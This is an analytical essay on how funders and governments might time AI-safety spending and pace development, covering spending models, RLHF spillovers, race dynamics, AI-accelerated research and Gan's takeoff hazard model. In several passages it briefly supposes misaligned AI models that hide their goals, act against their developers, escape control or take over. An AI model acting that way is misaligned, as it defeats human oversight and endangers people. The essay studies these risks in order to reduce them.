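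With decades to spare, a funder facing a hard problem therefore gains by saving until the money has grown enough to reach the steep part. If the problem is easy, the funder is already near the steep part, and early spending can improve the odds at every later date. If AGI is probably only a few years away, savings have little time to grow. A funder facing an easy problem then soon passes the steepest part and can keep some money in case AGI comes late. If the problem is hard, each extra unit spent is worth more than the one before, so the funder keeps spending.

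The advice for short timelines changes if success is unlikely enough. Cook and Corlouer describe a case in which the median arrival date for AGI is 2030, the chance of success starts at 0.1%, the discount rate is low and research can largely substitute for influence. The best schedule then saves money for the possibility that AGI arrives late, because almost nothing the funder can afford would help if it arrived early.

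How much the spending rate matters depends heavily on the difficulty of alignment and the median arrival date. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raises U by at least 39% when alignment is moderately difficult and the median is 2030, but by only about 1.6% when alignment is hard and the median is 2050. When alignment is hard and the median is 2030, spending almost nine times as fast raises U by about 12%, which would raise a 5% chance of success to 5.6%.

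### Bigger budgets and earlier warnings

Cook and Corlouer assumed a starting budget of $4 billion. They also calculated U for much smaller and larger budgets:

| Starting budget | U |
|---|---|
| $400 million | 0.092 |
| $4 billion | 0.317 |
| $40 billion | 0.668 |

These values understate the chance of success because of the discount. Even certain success in 2040 would count as only 0.70, so 0.668 may represent a chance well above two thirds. Raising the budget from $4 billion to $40 billion adds more to U than raising it from $400 million to $4 billion, but each extra dollar adds less than a sixth as much. A funder with the smallest budget should save at first, while one with the largest can spend toward the steep part of the curve from the start.

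Advance warning would help too. Cook and Corlouer consider a "fire alarm", a moment when funders learn exactly when AGI will arrive and can quickly spend some of their remaining money. Spending 10% of what remains over six months raises U by 36%, and spending 20% over a year raises it by 56%. By comparison, a 50% larger budget raises U by 22%.

The fire-alarm gains are unreliable. Cook later accepted a criticism from the economist Phil Trammell that this part of the model is "subtly problematic", but he has not recalculated the results. In the model, the value of spending after the alarm, relative to spending before it, depends on the unit of money. Research output grows with spending to the power of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, so counting the same spending in dollars instead of millions of dollars multiplies the pre-alarm spending term by 63 and the post-alarm term by only 2.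 The spending rates in the table assume no alarm, so the mistake doesn't affect them.

### The value of a better forecast

The best spending rate depends heavily on the arrival date, so funders might gain from studying the date before they spend. Cook (2022) estimated this gain in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, using one forecast with a median of 2027 and another, from Metaculus, with a median of 2039. If a funder who is nearly certain of the later forecast becomes nearly certain of the earlier one and changes schedule accordingly, U rises by about 40%. Switching from the earlier forecast to the later one raises U by about 20%.

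Both gains assume that the new forecast is right, so neither is the expected return on a study. If a study had a 10% chance of producing the larger change in forecast and otherwise changed nothing, its expected benefit would be about 4%.

Cook found little or no gain when a funder's confidence in one of the forecasts moved by less than ten percentage points. This is expected near an optimum, where the loss from a mistake grows roughly with the square of its size. If a complete reversal is worth 40%, an update a tenth as large is worth about 0.4%.

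It is less clear which mistake is worse. Cook's headline figures suggest that funders lose more by wrongly expecting AGI to come late. In his discussion, however, he writes that people who start out very confident that AGI will come soon gain more, especially when alignment is hard. He was less confident in these results than in his earlier ones.

### Dickens's simpler models

Michael Dickens, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, reached much lower spending rates with only six inputs. His funder makes one decision per decade for two centuries. The arrival date and the amount of research needed are both log-normal, and difficulty is also log-normal in NARROW. If the funder has paid for enough research when AGI arrives, humanity survives and the funder gets utility proportional to the logarithm of the remaining money. Otherwise everyone dies and the money is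 worthless.

If the median arrival date is around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at 3% a year. If it is a century away, the funder spends nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even if it is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% afterwards.

Part of the gap between Dickens's 5% and Cook and Corlouer's 25% to 35% comes from how they value money left unspent when AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer give it no value. Dickens did the same in an earlier draft, and the funder then spent far more each decade, in some conditions the whole budget at once. Before using either model, a funder therefore has to decide whether charitable money will still buy things that matter after AGI. Restraint makes sense if it will, but this reason for saving disappears if AGI makes the money useless.

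Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, dropped research difficulty altogether to plan his own donations. If he knew the date when AI would make his money irrelevant, he would give an equal amount every year until then. Since he doesn't, he divides the money among the possible dates according to their probabilities and spreads each portion evenly. The amount to give in year T, as a share of starting wealth, is

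x(T) = ∫ p(t)/t dt, from T onwards.

Under one rule for timing donations, a donor gives 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year if the arrival date is equally likely to be 5 or 10 years away. If the median is 7 years and the spread is wide, the donor gives about 20% in the first year and less each year after. The rule ignores investment returns and assumes that steady giving is best, whereas the larger models try to work out whether it is.

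### Forty guesses and one funder

Cook and Corlouer's model has around 40 inputs, most of them personal guesses. Cook later varied nearly all of them at random and looked for spending schedules that did well on average. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few samples and allowed for a fire alarm, which probably lowered the rates. The results still support spending more than 3% a year, but the case for 35% depends on confidence that AGI is close.

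A spending rate of 35% would also have been hard to carry out, because it means spending $1.4 billion in the first year, nearly four times the $365 million that Cook and Corlouer estimated funders had spent on AI risk in all previous years combined. The research equation allows such a jump. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, talent will be in short supply and tens of billions of dollars will be difficult to use well. It concludes that people who can start work immediately have the most effect on preventing an AI takeover if automation is close to two years away, while funders have the most effect if it is closer to ten.

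Cook and Corlouer think their model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out research by anyone else, especially if AGI is far off. If academics and companies do most of the work, it hardly matters when the funder spends. Waiting can also shrink a donor's share of total funding. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, imagines a donor whose $1 billion would be half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits for it to grow tenfold, other AI investors' money will have grown tenfold too, and the $10 billion may be only 1% of annual funding of a trillion dollars. The argument assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of the total, which is roughly right if research has logarithmic returns, as under WIDE.

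Carol N was replying to the philosopher Will MacAskill. *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, which MacAskill wrote with Tom Davidson for Forethought, argues that donors should spend most of their money once AI can replace human workers. Organisations could then grow without having to find staff, and AI investments might have returned 10 to 100 times their value. According to Carol N, MacAskill's draft estimate was that a large donor should give about 5% of their budget before the end of 2029, while Carol N favours 30% to 50%. Spread evenly over the period, MacAskill's figure is about 1.5% a year and Carol N's is 9% to 15%.

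Much of this disagreement is about, in Cook and Corlouer's terms, the returns to spending after the fire alarm. Cook assumed that money would make little difference by then, while MacAskill and Davidson expect it to buy as many capable AI researchers as a donor can afford. MacAskill does worry that philanthropy may depend on real-world lessons that have to be learned one after another, which no amount of AI labour could speed up. Carol N makes a similar point about new organisations, which need years to find out what works and earn trust. If they are right, some money has to be spent early even if most of the research happens late.

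### A fixed date and an old budget

In Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder can't change the arrival date. Influence may include getting a law passed, but if that law delayed AGI, the model wouldn't count the benefit of the delay. Cook and Corlouer thought funders had too little power over early arrival dates for this to matter much. Under WIDE, however, a three-year delay is worth slightly more than doubling the research stock, provided that research continues as before. Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, report that substantial money and effort now go into slowing AI as well as aligning it. A model can't compare the two if spending can't change the arrival date. Cook and Corlouer suggest making the arrival distribution depend on influence, which would raise the best rate of spending on influence.

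The $4 billion budget is also out of date. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) put the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year, dependent on two stock-market listings. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expected the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charities. Anthropic has since gone public. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven founders say they will give away 80% of theirs.

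Even a tenth of $40 billion a year would give AI safety $4 billion annually, as much as the model's entire starting budget. But a larger budget now doesn't put the field at the point on the S-curve that Cook and Corlouer calculated for $40 billion, because the funder in their model had the money in 2022 and could spread it over decades.

The new money is also much less steady than the smooth growth in the model. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that leading AI companies lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and suspects that the main safety funders are heavily invested in AI. One commenter cited an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher, if anything. A crash would probably mean AGI was further away than people had thought, so funders would lose money just as they gained time to use it. If AGI came quickly,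 they might be very rich but have only months to spend the money.

Recent forecasts leave less time than any scenario Cook and Corlouer studied. Their earliest median, 2030, was eight years away when they wrote. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median for superintelligence, a more advanced milestone than AGI, at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. That is little more than a year away, so even the 35% rate comes from a scenario with far more time. Under Dickens's 2026 rule, a donor who accepted Jurkovic's median would give away more than half of their money before the spring of 2028.

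## When safety research brings capabilities forward

Cook and Corlouer treat the arrival date as fixed, but some safety research makes AI more useful, and useful AI attracts money and talent that bring dangerous AI closer. A model can allow for this by making the arrival date endogenous, so that it depends on what happens inside the model. Such research then adds to the stock of safety knowledge but shortens the time left to build it.

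### The break-even condition

Let x be the amount of safety effort, R(t, x) the research stock at time t, and T(x) the arrival date, which comes sooner as x rises. What matters is the stock on the day of arrival, R(T(x), x). A little extra effort changes that stock at the rate

∂R/∂x + (∂R/∂t) × T′(x).

∂R/∂x is the knowledge that the extra effort adds by a given date. ∂R/∂t is how fast the stock of knowledge is growing just before arrival. T′(x) is negative, so multiplying it by ∂R/∂t gives the knowledge lost because arrival comes sooner. Extra effort helps only if it adds more knowledge than is lost to the earlier arrival. A funder can apply this condition without knowing how hard alignment is, since a larger stock on arrival never lowers the chance of a solution.

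In the running example, the stock grows 25% a year. If a programme adds 10% to the stock at every date and brings arrival forward by Δ years, it breaks even when

1.1 × exp(−0.25Δ) = 1, so Δ = ln(1.1) / 0.25 = 0.38 years, or 4.6 months.

Under WIDE, the programme raises the chance of a solution by 1.4 percentage points if the arrival date doesn't change. If arrival comes a year sooner, the chance falls by 2.2 points. Each month of research time is worth about 2.1% of the stock.

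Losing time does more harm when the field is growing quickly. If the stock grew 50% a year, the same programme would do net harm once it brought arrival forward by more than 2.3 months. At 7.5% a year, the rate that follows from Cook's central guess about diminishing returns, the threshold would be 15 months.

A programme might also speed up capability research permanently instead of causing a single jump. Suppose it adds 10% to the safety stock and makes capability research 5% faster from now on. The programme then helps if AI would otherwise have arrived within eight years and does harm if AI would have taken longer, because the speed-up removes more time the later AI would have arrived.

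The safety field as a whole passes this test easily. Suppose AI is ten years away and expanding the field by a tenth adds 10% to the stock. The expansion would do harm only if safety researchers were responsible for about 40% of all capabilities progress. Harm is much more likely to come from a few projects with unusually large spillovers.

### Training from human feedback

Critics have accused one safety project in particular, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), of such spillovers. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers they would rate highly. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. One critic replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had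 set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft.

Christiano thought RLHF had mattered little commercially. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good the underlying models had become. He also expected other developers to adopt RLHF once it became profitable.

The evidence was thin on both sides. OpenAI had trained one GPT-3.5 model by imitation and a later one with RLHF, and Christiano had seen comparisons showing a real but modest improvement. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, apparently trained without RLHF, and considered it too badly behaved to be a viable product. But the two OpenAI models may have used different data, and Microsoft may have trained its chatbot poorly.

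Under the break-even condition, the dispute is about whether safety research gains enough to make up for the time lost. The table shows the gain needed to offset each estimated loss, if the stock grows 25% a year.

| Estimate | Arrival comes sooner by | Gain in the research stock needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, for his own work on RLHF and early language models | A few days | About 0.2% |
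| Christiano, for the release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 0.5% to 1.9% |
| The critic, for the release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | 3.9% to 8% |

If the stock on arrival were 10,000 person-years, 0.2% of it would be 20 person-years and 8% would be 800. Many later safety methods build on RLHF, so a gain of 20 person-years is easy to believe, but a gain of 800 is much harder. However, RLHF was responsible for only part of ChatGPT's effect.

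Most of the gap between the two ChatGPT estimates comes from different views about investment. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had drawn an extra $10 billion into AI, when total annual investment was between $200 billion and $500 billion. Christiano replied that a 2% to 5% increase in investment might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thought that this money would go disproportionately to companies aiming directly at AGI, and so would have three to five times the effect. Publicity could also slow AI down, since a public alarmed by chatbots may support regulation.

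Another commenter argued that the safety researchers' work on RLHF either achieved nothing, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. The break-even condition supports both points. If RLHF would have appeared two years later without safety researchers, their work gave the methods built on it a two-year head start, but it gave capabilities a head start too. The commenter's argument doesn't show which was worth more.

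### Safety gains that developers spend on performance

Better safety methods can also encourage developers to build riskier systems, much as better brakes can encourage people to drive faster. The political scientist Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and their co-authors have studied this safety-performance trade-off in a series of models. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, apply it to developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. If a developer spends X_p units of compute on performance and X_s on safety, then

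p = B × X_p^β and s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

Here p is the system's performance and s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance. A and B measure how good the technology is for safety and performance, respectively. The exponents α and β show how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ shows how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. The winner gets a fixed prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer suffers a loss.

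Suppose two identical developers compete, safety and performance each grow with the square root of compute, θ and B are both 1, and a disaster would do each developer harm equal to half the value of the prize. If A is 10, the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is 20%. Doubling A would cut the risk to 11% if neither developer changed its spending. But both now have a reason to move compute from safety to performance. In the new Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its own spending alone, the risk is 14%. This shift cancels about a third of the safety gain without improving either developer's chance of winning.

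Better safety technology still lowers the risk in this case, partly because the prize is fixed. If more capable systems are worth more, a developer may use the whole safety gain to build a more powerful system. Take a single developer whose system is worth p^m if there is no disaster and nothing if there is. Suppose the odds of avoiding disaster are A/p^θ, with θ larger than m. The most profitable choice of p then leaves a disaster risk of exactly

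m / θ,

regardless of how good safety technology is. With m at 0.2 and θ at 2, the risk is 10%. If A doubles, the developer raises performance by 41% and the risk stays at 10%.

The risk rises if m grows as systems become more capable, for example because they open up much larger markets. If the better technology leads the developer to a performance level where m is 0.3, the risk rises to 15%. Total risk can also rise if safer methods lead a second company to enter the market. Two developers that each carry an independent 10% risk together create a 19% risk.

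Jensen and colleagues' equations contain no dates, but in a model that did include them, higher performance would usually mean that capabilities arrive earlier. A safety method that developers convert into performance would therefore have a large T′(x), even if its inventors never worked on capabilities.

### Cheap compute and subsidies

Cheaper compute has similarly mixed effects, because developers can use it for both safety and performance. If a developer doubles the compute it uses for each, the odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). When safety and performance each grow with the square root of compute (α = β = 0.5), the odds improve by 19% if θ is 0.5 and worsen by 16% if θ is 1.5.

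Jensen and colleagues find that raising the price of compute makes identical developers safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. A tax on AI chips would then reduce risk if safety gets harder quickly as performance rises, and increase it otherwise. This rule is hard to apply mainly because θ is unknown for dangerous systems. The paper cites a 2022 result in which language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the models grew, but harmless answers from a chatbot are weak evidence of how hard it is to control AI that could disempower people.

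A modest subsidy for one developer can raise the risk, but a very large one brings it close to zero, because rivals can hardly compete and the subsidised developer can spend freely on safety. The result for very large subsidies depends on the prize being fixed, because a developer that wanted a more powerful system for its own sake might spend the subsidy on performance even after its rivals had dropped out.

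In Jensen and colleagues' model, a government subsidy for the more cautious developer is reliably better than one for its rival only if the winner alone can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is far easier. If their opinions differ less, subsidising the less cautious developer can be safer. That developer has a comfortable lead and less reason to cut corners, and its cautious rival is unlikely to respond by cutting corners.

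Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of inputs and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tested, but they didn't prove these results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), published three years later, describes the trade-off between compute and safety as a familiar mechanism and sets out to measure how large the effects of competition are.

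Jensen and colleagues also summarise related work on sharing technology and information. Stafford and Trager found that a leader who is far enough ahead may gain by sharing technology with a rival that agrees to leave the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that making developers' capabilities public usually reduces risk, except in a fiercely competitive race where cutting corners on safety almost guarantees victory.

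### When AI does the safety research

More capable AI can also speed up safety research, a benefit that the simple break-even calculation leaves out. In Carlsmith's toy model, a developer must keep its capability frontier inside its safety range, and both can grow through feedback loops. AI helps developers build more capable AI, and AI that they can use safely helps them extend the safety range, which lets them use more capable AI safely. Carlsmith expects disaster if alignment is fairly hard, capability research gains far more from AI labour than safety research does, and developers show little restraint.

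The effect of faster AI progress then depends on where in the process developers save time. Let τ(c) be the time that AI spends at capability level c, and ρ(c) the rate at which researchers make safety progress with AI of that level. The safety research done before AI becomes dangerous is the sum of

ρ(c) × τ(c)

over all the earlier levels.

Suppose researchers do one unit of safety work a year with today's AI, two with the next generation and six with the last generation before dangerous AI. If each generation lasts a year, they do nine units in total. *Against racing to AGI* assumes for simplicity that racing doubles the speed of development, which halves the length of each generation. Researchers would then do only 4.5 units, unless the race also made them more productive with each generation.

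Spillovers from safety research might shorten only one of these periods. Losing six months with today's AI would mean losing half a unit, while losing six months with the final generation would mean losing three. This supports another part of Christiano's defence of RLHF. He expected most effective safety work to happen when researchers had systems close to being dangerous, and he thought that holding back RLHF would slow progress at first but speed it up later, when companies caught up. If he was right, RLHF mostly used up months when safety work was less productive. But the argument depends on later progress being slower than it would have been without RLHF.

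*Against racing to AGI* also sets out the case for speed. If alignment researchers quickly learn all they can from each generation of AI and then have to wait for the next one, extra time with each generation is worth little. The paper replies that much safety research would lose its value in a race anyway. Tests for dangerous capabilities and hidden goals are useful only if a developer that gets a bad result can stop, and a developer determined to win may not stop.

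Carlsmith argues that restraint is most valuable in a "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to transform safety research but can't yet overpower humanity. In the example, a one-year pause with the last generation would add six units of safety work, compared with one unit for a pause today. Better security could make the sweet spot last longer by preventing more capable systems from escaping control. Carlsmith isn't sure that the sweet spot exists, or that it would last long. He also warns against relying on companies to race to it and then stop, since by then they would have momentum and no practice at stopping.

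According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that AI can help with alignment before people make radical progress on it themselves. They think people may first have to enhance their own intelligence, which would require a long pause. If they are right, ρ(c) in the formula would stay low at every level of c, and faster AI progress would only reduce the time available.

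The toy model simplifies safety as well. Carlsmith treats capability as a single scale and notes that a developer able to build a system safely may still build it unsafely. A commenter on his essay objected that an AI's safety depends on much more than its capability. Of two equally capable systems, one could therefore fall inside the safety range and the other outside it, because only one has internet access or because their training histories differ.

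### How much AI is speeding up capabilities

The arrival date now depends partly on AI labour. The strongest evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

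The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and says that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Data from unreleased models makes it hard to argue that progress made one jump and otherwise continued at its old rate, though according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who saw only the public models could still argue this. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

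Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than twice the research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay independently.

Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times.

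Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But people judge their own productivity poorly, and METR (2026) had earlier criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and question framing. Counting code doesn't solve this measurement problem, because researchers do much more than write code. Thomas Kwa considers the case where this other work is a strict bottleneck. If it took half of a researcher's time and AI couldn't speed it up, even instant coding would only double output.

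Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that makes capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research. In early November 2026 the company said it might soon meet this threshold, and within days it announced that it had, based on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

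If AI labour keeps improving AI, the speed-up will grow, as capability research does in Gan's equations. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The table is based on the milder assumption that the speed-up stays constant. Arrival is ten years away at the old pace, and the safety stock keeps growing 25% a year.

| Speed of capability progress | Years until arrival | Chance of a solution, WIDE | Chance of a solution, NARROW |
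|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 10 | 36% | 50% |
| 1.4 times | 7.1 | 26% | 24% |
| 2 times | 5 | 18% | 11% |
| 3 times | 3.3 | 12% | 5% |

### Whether safety research has kept pace

These chances are too low if AI has also sped up safety research. Comparable figures for safety research are hard to find. METR's estimate can't substitute for them because it relies largely on tasks with clear answers, while some of the most important questions in alignment, such as whether a model is hiding its goals, have no known answers to check against. Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers don't show how much faster the whole field is moving, because they covered only problems that people know how to score.

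In the running example, if dangerous AI arrives in five years instead of ten, safety researchers would have to produce about 4.5 times as much each year, starting now, to reach the same stock of research by arrival. Doubling their output would not be enough, because the field would have been largest in the five lost years.

If safety researchers get the same tenfold increase in labour that Cotra estimates for capability research, and labour and compute matter equally for them too, their output rises by a factor of 3.2. The chance of a solution within five years is then 32% under WIDE and 38% under NARROW, compared with 36% and 50% if AI had taken ten years to arrive at the old pace. AI labour would make up for most of the lost time, but only if developers gave safety teams as much AI labour, relative to their size, as capability teams.

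Safety research that needs little compute could gain more from the extra labour, but the work that AI can't yet speed up would limit the gain. Even with unlimited compute, AI would have to speed up about 86% of the work tenfold to raise total output by a factor of 4.5. If it sped up only half of the work tenfold, output would rise by a factor of 1.8.

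## Safety learning during the final takeoff

If safety researchers do their most valuable work with the last AI systems built before dangerous ones, how developers use the final months matters a great deal. Li Gan models those months in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The takeoff period starts when AI can fully automate software engineering, which forecasters call the Automated Coder milestone. It ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task.

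Gan asks whether a government can promise both that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that safety measures will delay AI by no more than a fixed number of months. The answer depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, but the government has to make its promises before anyone knows that.

### The AI Futures Project's example

The main numbers come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that a group of forecasters wrote in about a week in the summer of 2026. Members of the group put the median date for the Automated Coder between 2027 and 2030. They describe four ways for the American government to slow development:

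- a temporary pause, in which companies use all their compute to serve customers
- minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish
- a rule that companies may use AI in AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months
- a limit on each company's risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, with independent assessors to estimate it.

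The group thinks the risk limit would work best if implemented competently, because it rewards companies for being safe, not just for being slow. The group supposes that a takeoff at full speed would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that a risk limit might cut that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. These numbers are judgments rather than estimates from data. The group offers them "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, also gives 75%, but for a world with almost no dedicated safety effort, and gives 7% for a world with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work.

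The limit of 1% a month per company roughly follows from the 40% chance of catastrophe. That chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, which works out to about 0.95% a month for each of three companies over 18 months. But a company that slows down takes longer than 18 months, and over 30 months the same total works out to only 0.57% a month for each company. The AI Futures Project admits that even 1% is an enormous risk to permit. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

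### Having a model and building a stronger one

With compute doubling every six months, Gan's company has eight times as much by the end of an 18-month takeoff. At full speed the company spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at the end of the takeoff, and grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^0.5.

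K is total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) measures how much the company's own AI speeds up that research. Eight times the compute makes research 2.8 times as fast, and better AI multiplies that speed by ten, so by the end research runs 28 times as fast as at the start. The company takes 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and three months to cover the second.

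Safety knowledge, S, grows at the rate

dS/dt = a × σ × y(s).

Here σ is the knowledge that a month of research adds at the usual 5% safety share. The learning multiplier y(s) is 1 at that share and reaches 2.74 if safety gets all the compute. The productivity a is the great unknown. It equals 1 if safety research works as well as Gan assumes and 0.5 if it works half as well. Knowledge reduces the hazard, which at any moment is

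[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S cuts the hazard in half, both now and at every later level of capability.

The term h(F) is the state hazard, the danger of having a model. A misaligned model has another chance to act against its developers every month it is in use. The term k(F) × dF/dt is the step hazard, the danger of building a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Gan takes the distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and compares it to mountaineering, where each day at high altitude is dangerous and so is each stretch of climbing.

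Suppose a company takes twice as long to cross part of the capability scale and learns nothing about safety in the extra time. The danger from having its models doubles because they exist for twice as long, while the danger from building stronger ones stays the same because the company takes the same steps. Slowing down therefore makes a catastrophe more likely unless the company uses the extra time to learn about safety.

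In Gan's example, the two dangers contribute equally at full speed, and three quarters of the total falls in the last three months. The monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 at the start of the takeoff to 1.20 by the last day. If it stayed at 1.20 for a whole month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be 70%.

### Working backwards to a rate of learning

Gan has no measurements of what safety research achieves, so works backwards from the 75% and 40% probabilities, which correspond to cumulative hazards, −ln(1 − P), of 1.386 and 0.511. Gan assumes that the whole reduction comes from 12 extra months of safety research, which the risk limit gives the company at the start of the takeoff. The company's compute is assumed to stay constant during those months, and development then to proceed exactly as it would have at full speed.

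The value of σ that fits is 0.0861 a month, so a month of research removes 1 − e^(−0.0861), or 8.3%, of all later hazard. Twelve months leave 35.6% of it, which cuts the later cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. The company still has its first model during the pause, which adds 0.018. The total is 0.511, which gives the required 40%.

This calculation assumes that a risk limit reduces hazard only by adding research time. The AI Futures Project expected the limit also to make companies withdraw models that they caught misbehaving, choose safer but more expensive designs, and spend more on monitoring. If extra research accounted for only half of the fall in cumulative hazard, a month of it would remove about 3.3% of later hazard instead of 8.3%.

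### The minimum learning time

The deadline comes from competition with China. According to the AI Futures Project, American AI is four to eight months ahead, but China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying them. Gan therefore allows each level of capability to be delayed by up to 12 months, which gives the whole takeoff 30 months.

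The ceiling on the industry's hazard is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Gan chose this number so that a company that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling finishes exactly a year late.

Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Getting it under the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings, since 2^5.8 is about 57. If safety research gets all the compute, S grows by 0.0861 × 2.74 = 0.236 a month, so each halving takes 0.69 / 0.236, or 2.9 months. The company therefore needs at least 17.2 months. In general, with c for the ceiling,

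minimum learning time = ln(h(1) / c) / (a × σ × 2.74).

If research is less productive than assumed, the time needed grows in proportion. It reaches the full 30 months when a is 17.2 / 30, or 0.57. If a is any lower, the government can't keep both promises, however it schedules the work. If a is 0.5, for example, the strictest ceiling it could keep is 0.082 a month, or 2.7% per company.

The lower learning rate, 3.3% a month, fails this test. If the hazards are refitted to match that rate and the ceiling stays the same, the minimum learning time is about 34 months. The claim that both promises are possible therefore depends on how much of an invented 35-point improvement one attributes to research.

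### Learn, then replay

Even a productivity of 0.57 would not be enough in practice, because the calculation assumes that safety research gets all the compute for 30 months, which leaves none for building the stronger models. Gan proposes a policy that makes room for both. The company puts all its compute into safety research for a year while capability stays constant, then follows the full-speed development path it would otherwise have taken, exactly a year late.

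The replay needs only a small share of compute because the company keeps gaining compute while it learns. After a year the company has four times as much, so 12.5% of its compute does what 50% would have done at the start. The other 87.5% can stay on safety research, which continues at nearly its maximum speed while capability advances on the old schedule.

This policy meets both guarantees if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that productivity, the first year adds 1.96 to S and the replay adds 2.78, for a total of 4.74. The minimum learning time required only 4.05, but that calculation left out the danger of building the final model, which doubles the hazard at the last step. Nobody knows whether another policy could succeed if research is between 0.57 and 0.69 times as productive as assumed.

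| Lowest productivity the government must allow for | Cheapest policy of this type | Chance of catastrophe at that productivity | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 8% | 100% | 13% |
| 1 | Learn for 7.5 months, then split spare compute between safety and customers | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |

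At full speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 75% if research were as productive as assumed, and roughly 88% at 0.69. If a government plans for 0.69 and research is as productive as assumed, the risk of catastrophe under the stricter policy is only 2%.

The five-year losses look small because compute grows so fast that most of the services come late in the period. At full speed, customers receive nearly 14 times as much value over five years as over two. Gan also counts those services in full even if a catastrophe would probably have prevented them.

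### What a year of delay buys

Gan compares the AI Futures Project's options by letting each one delay AI by up to a year. The table also includes a variant of the pause that moves capability researchers' compute to safety. The risk at full speed is 75% in both columns.

| Rule | Chance of catastrophe, research as productive as assumed | Chance of catastrophe, research a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
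| Minimum compute shares for customers and safety | 16% | 60% |
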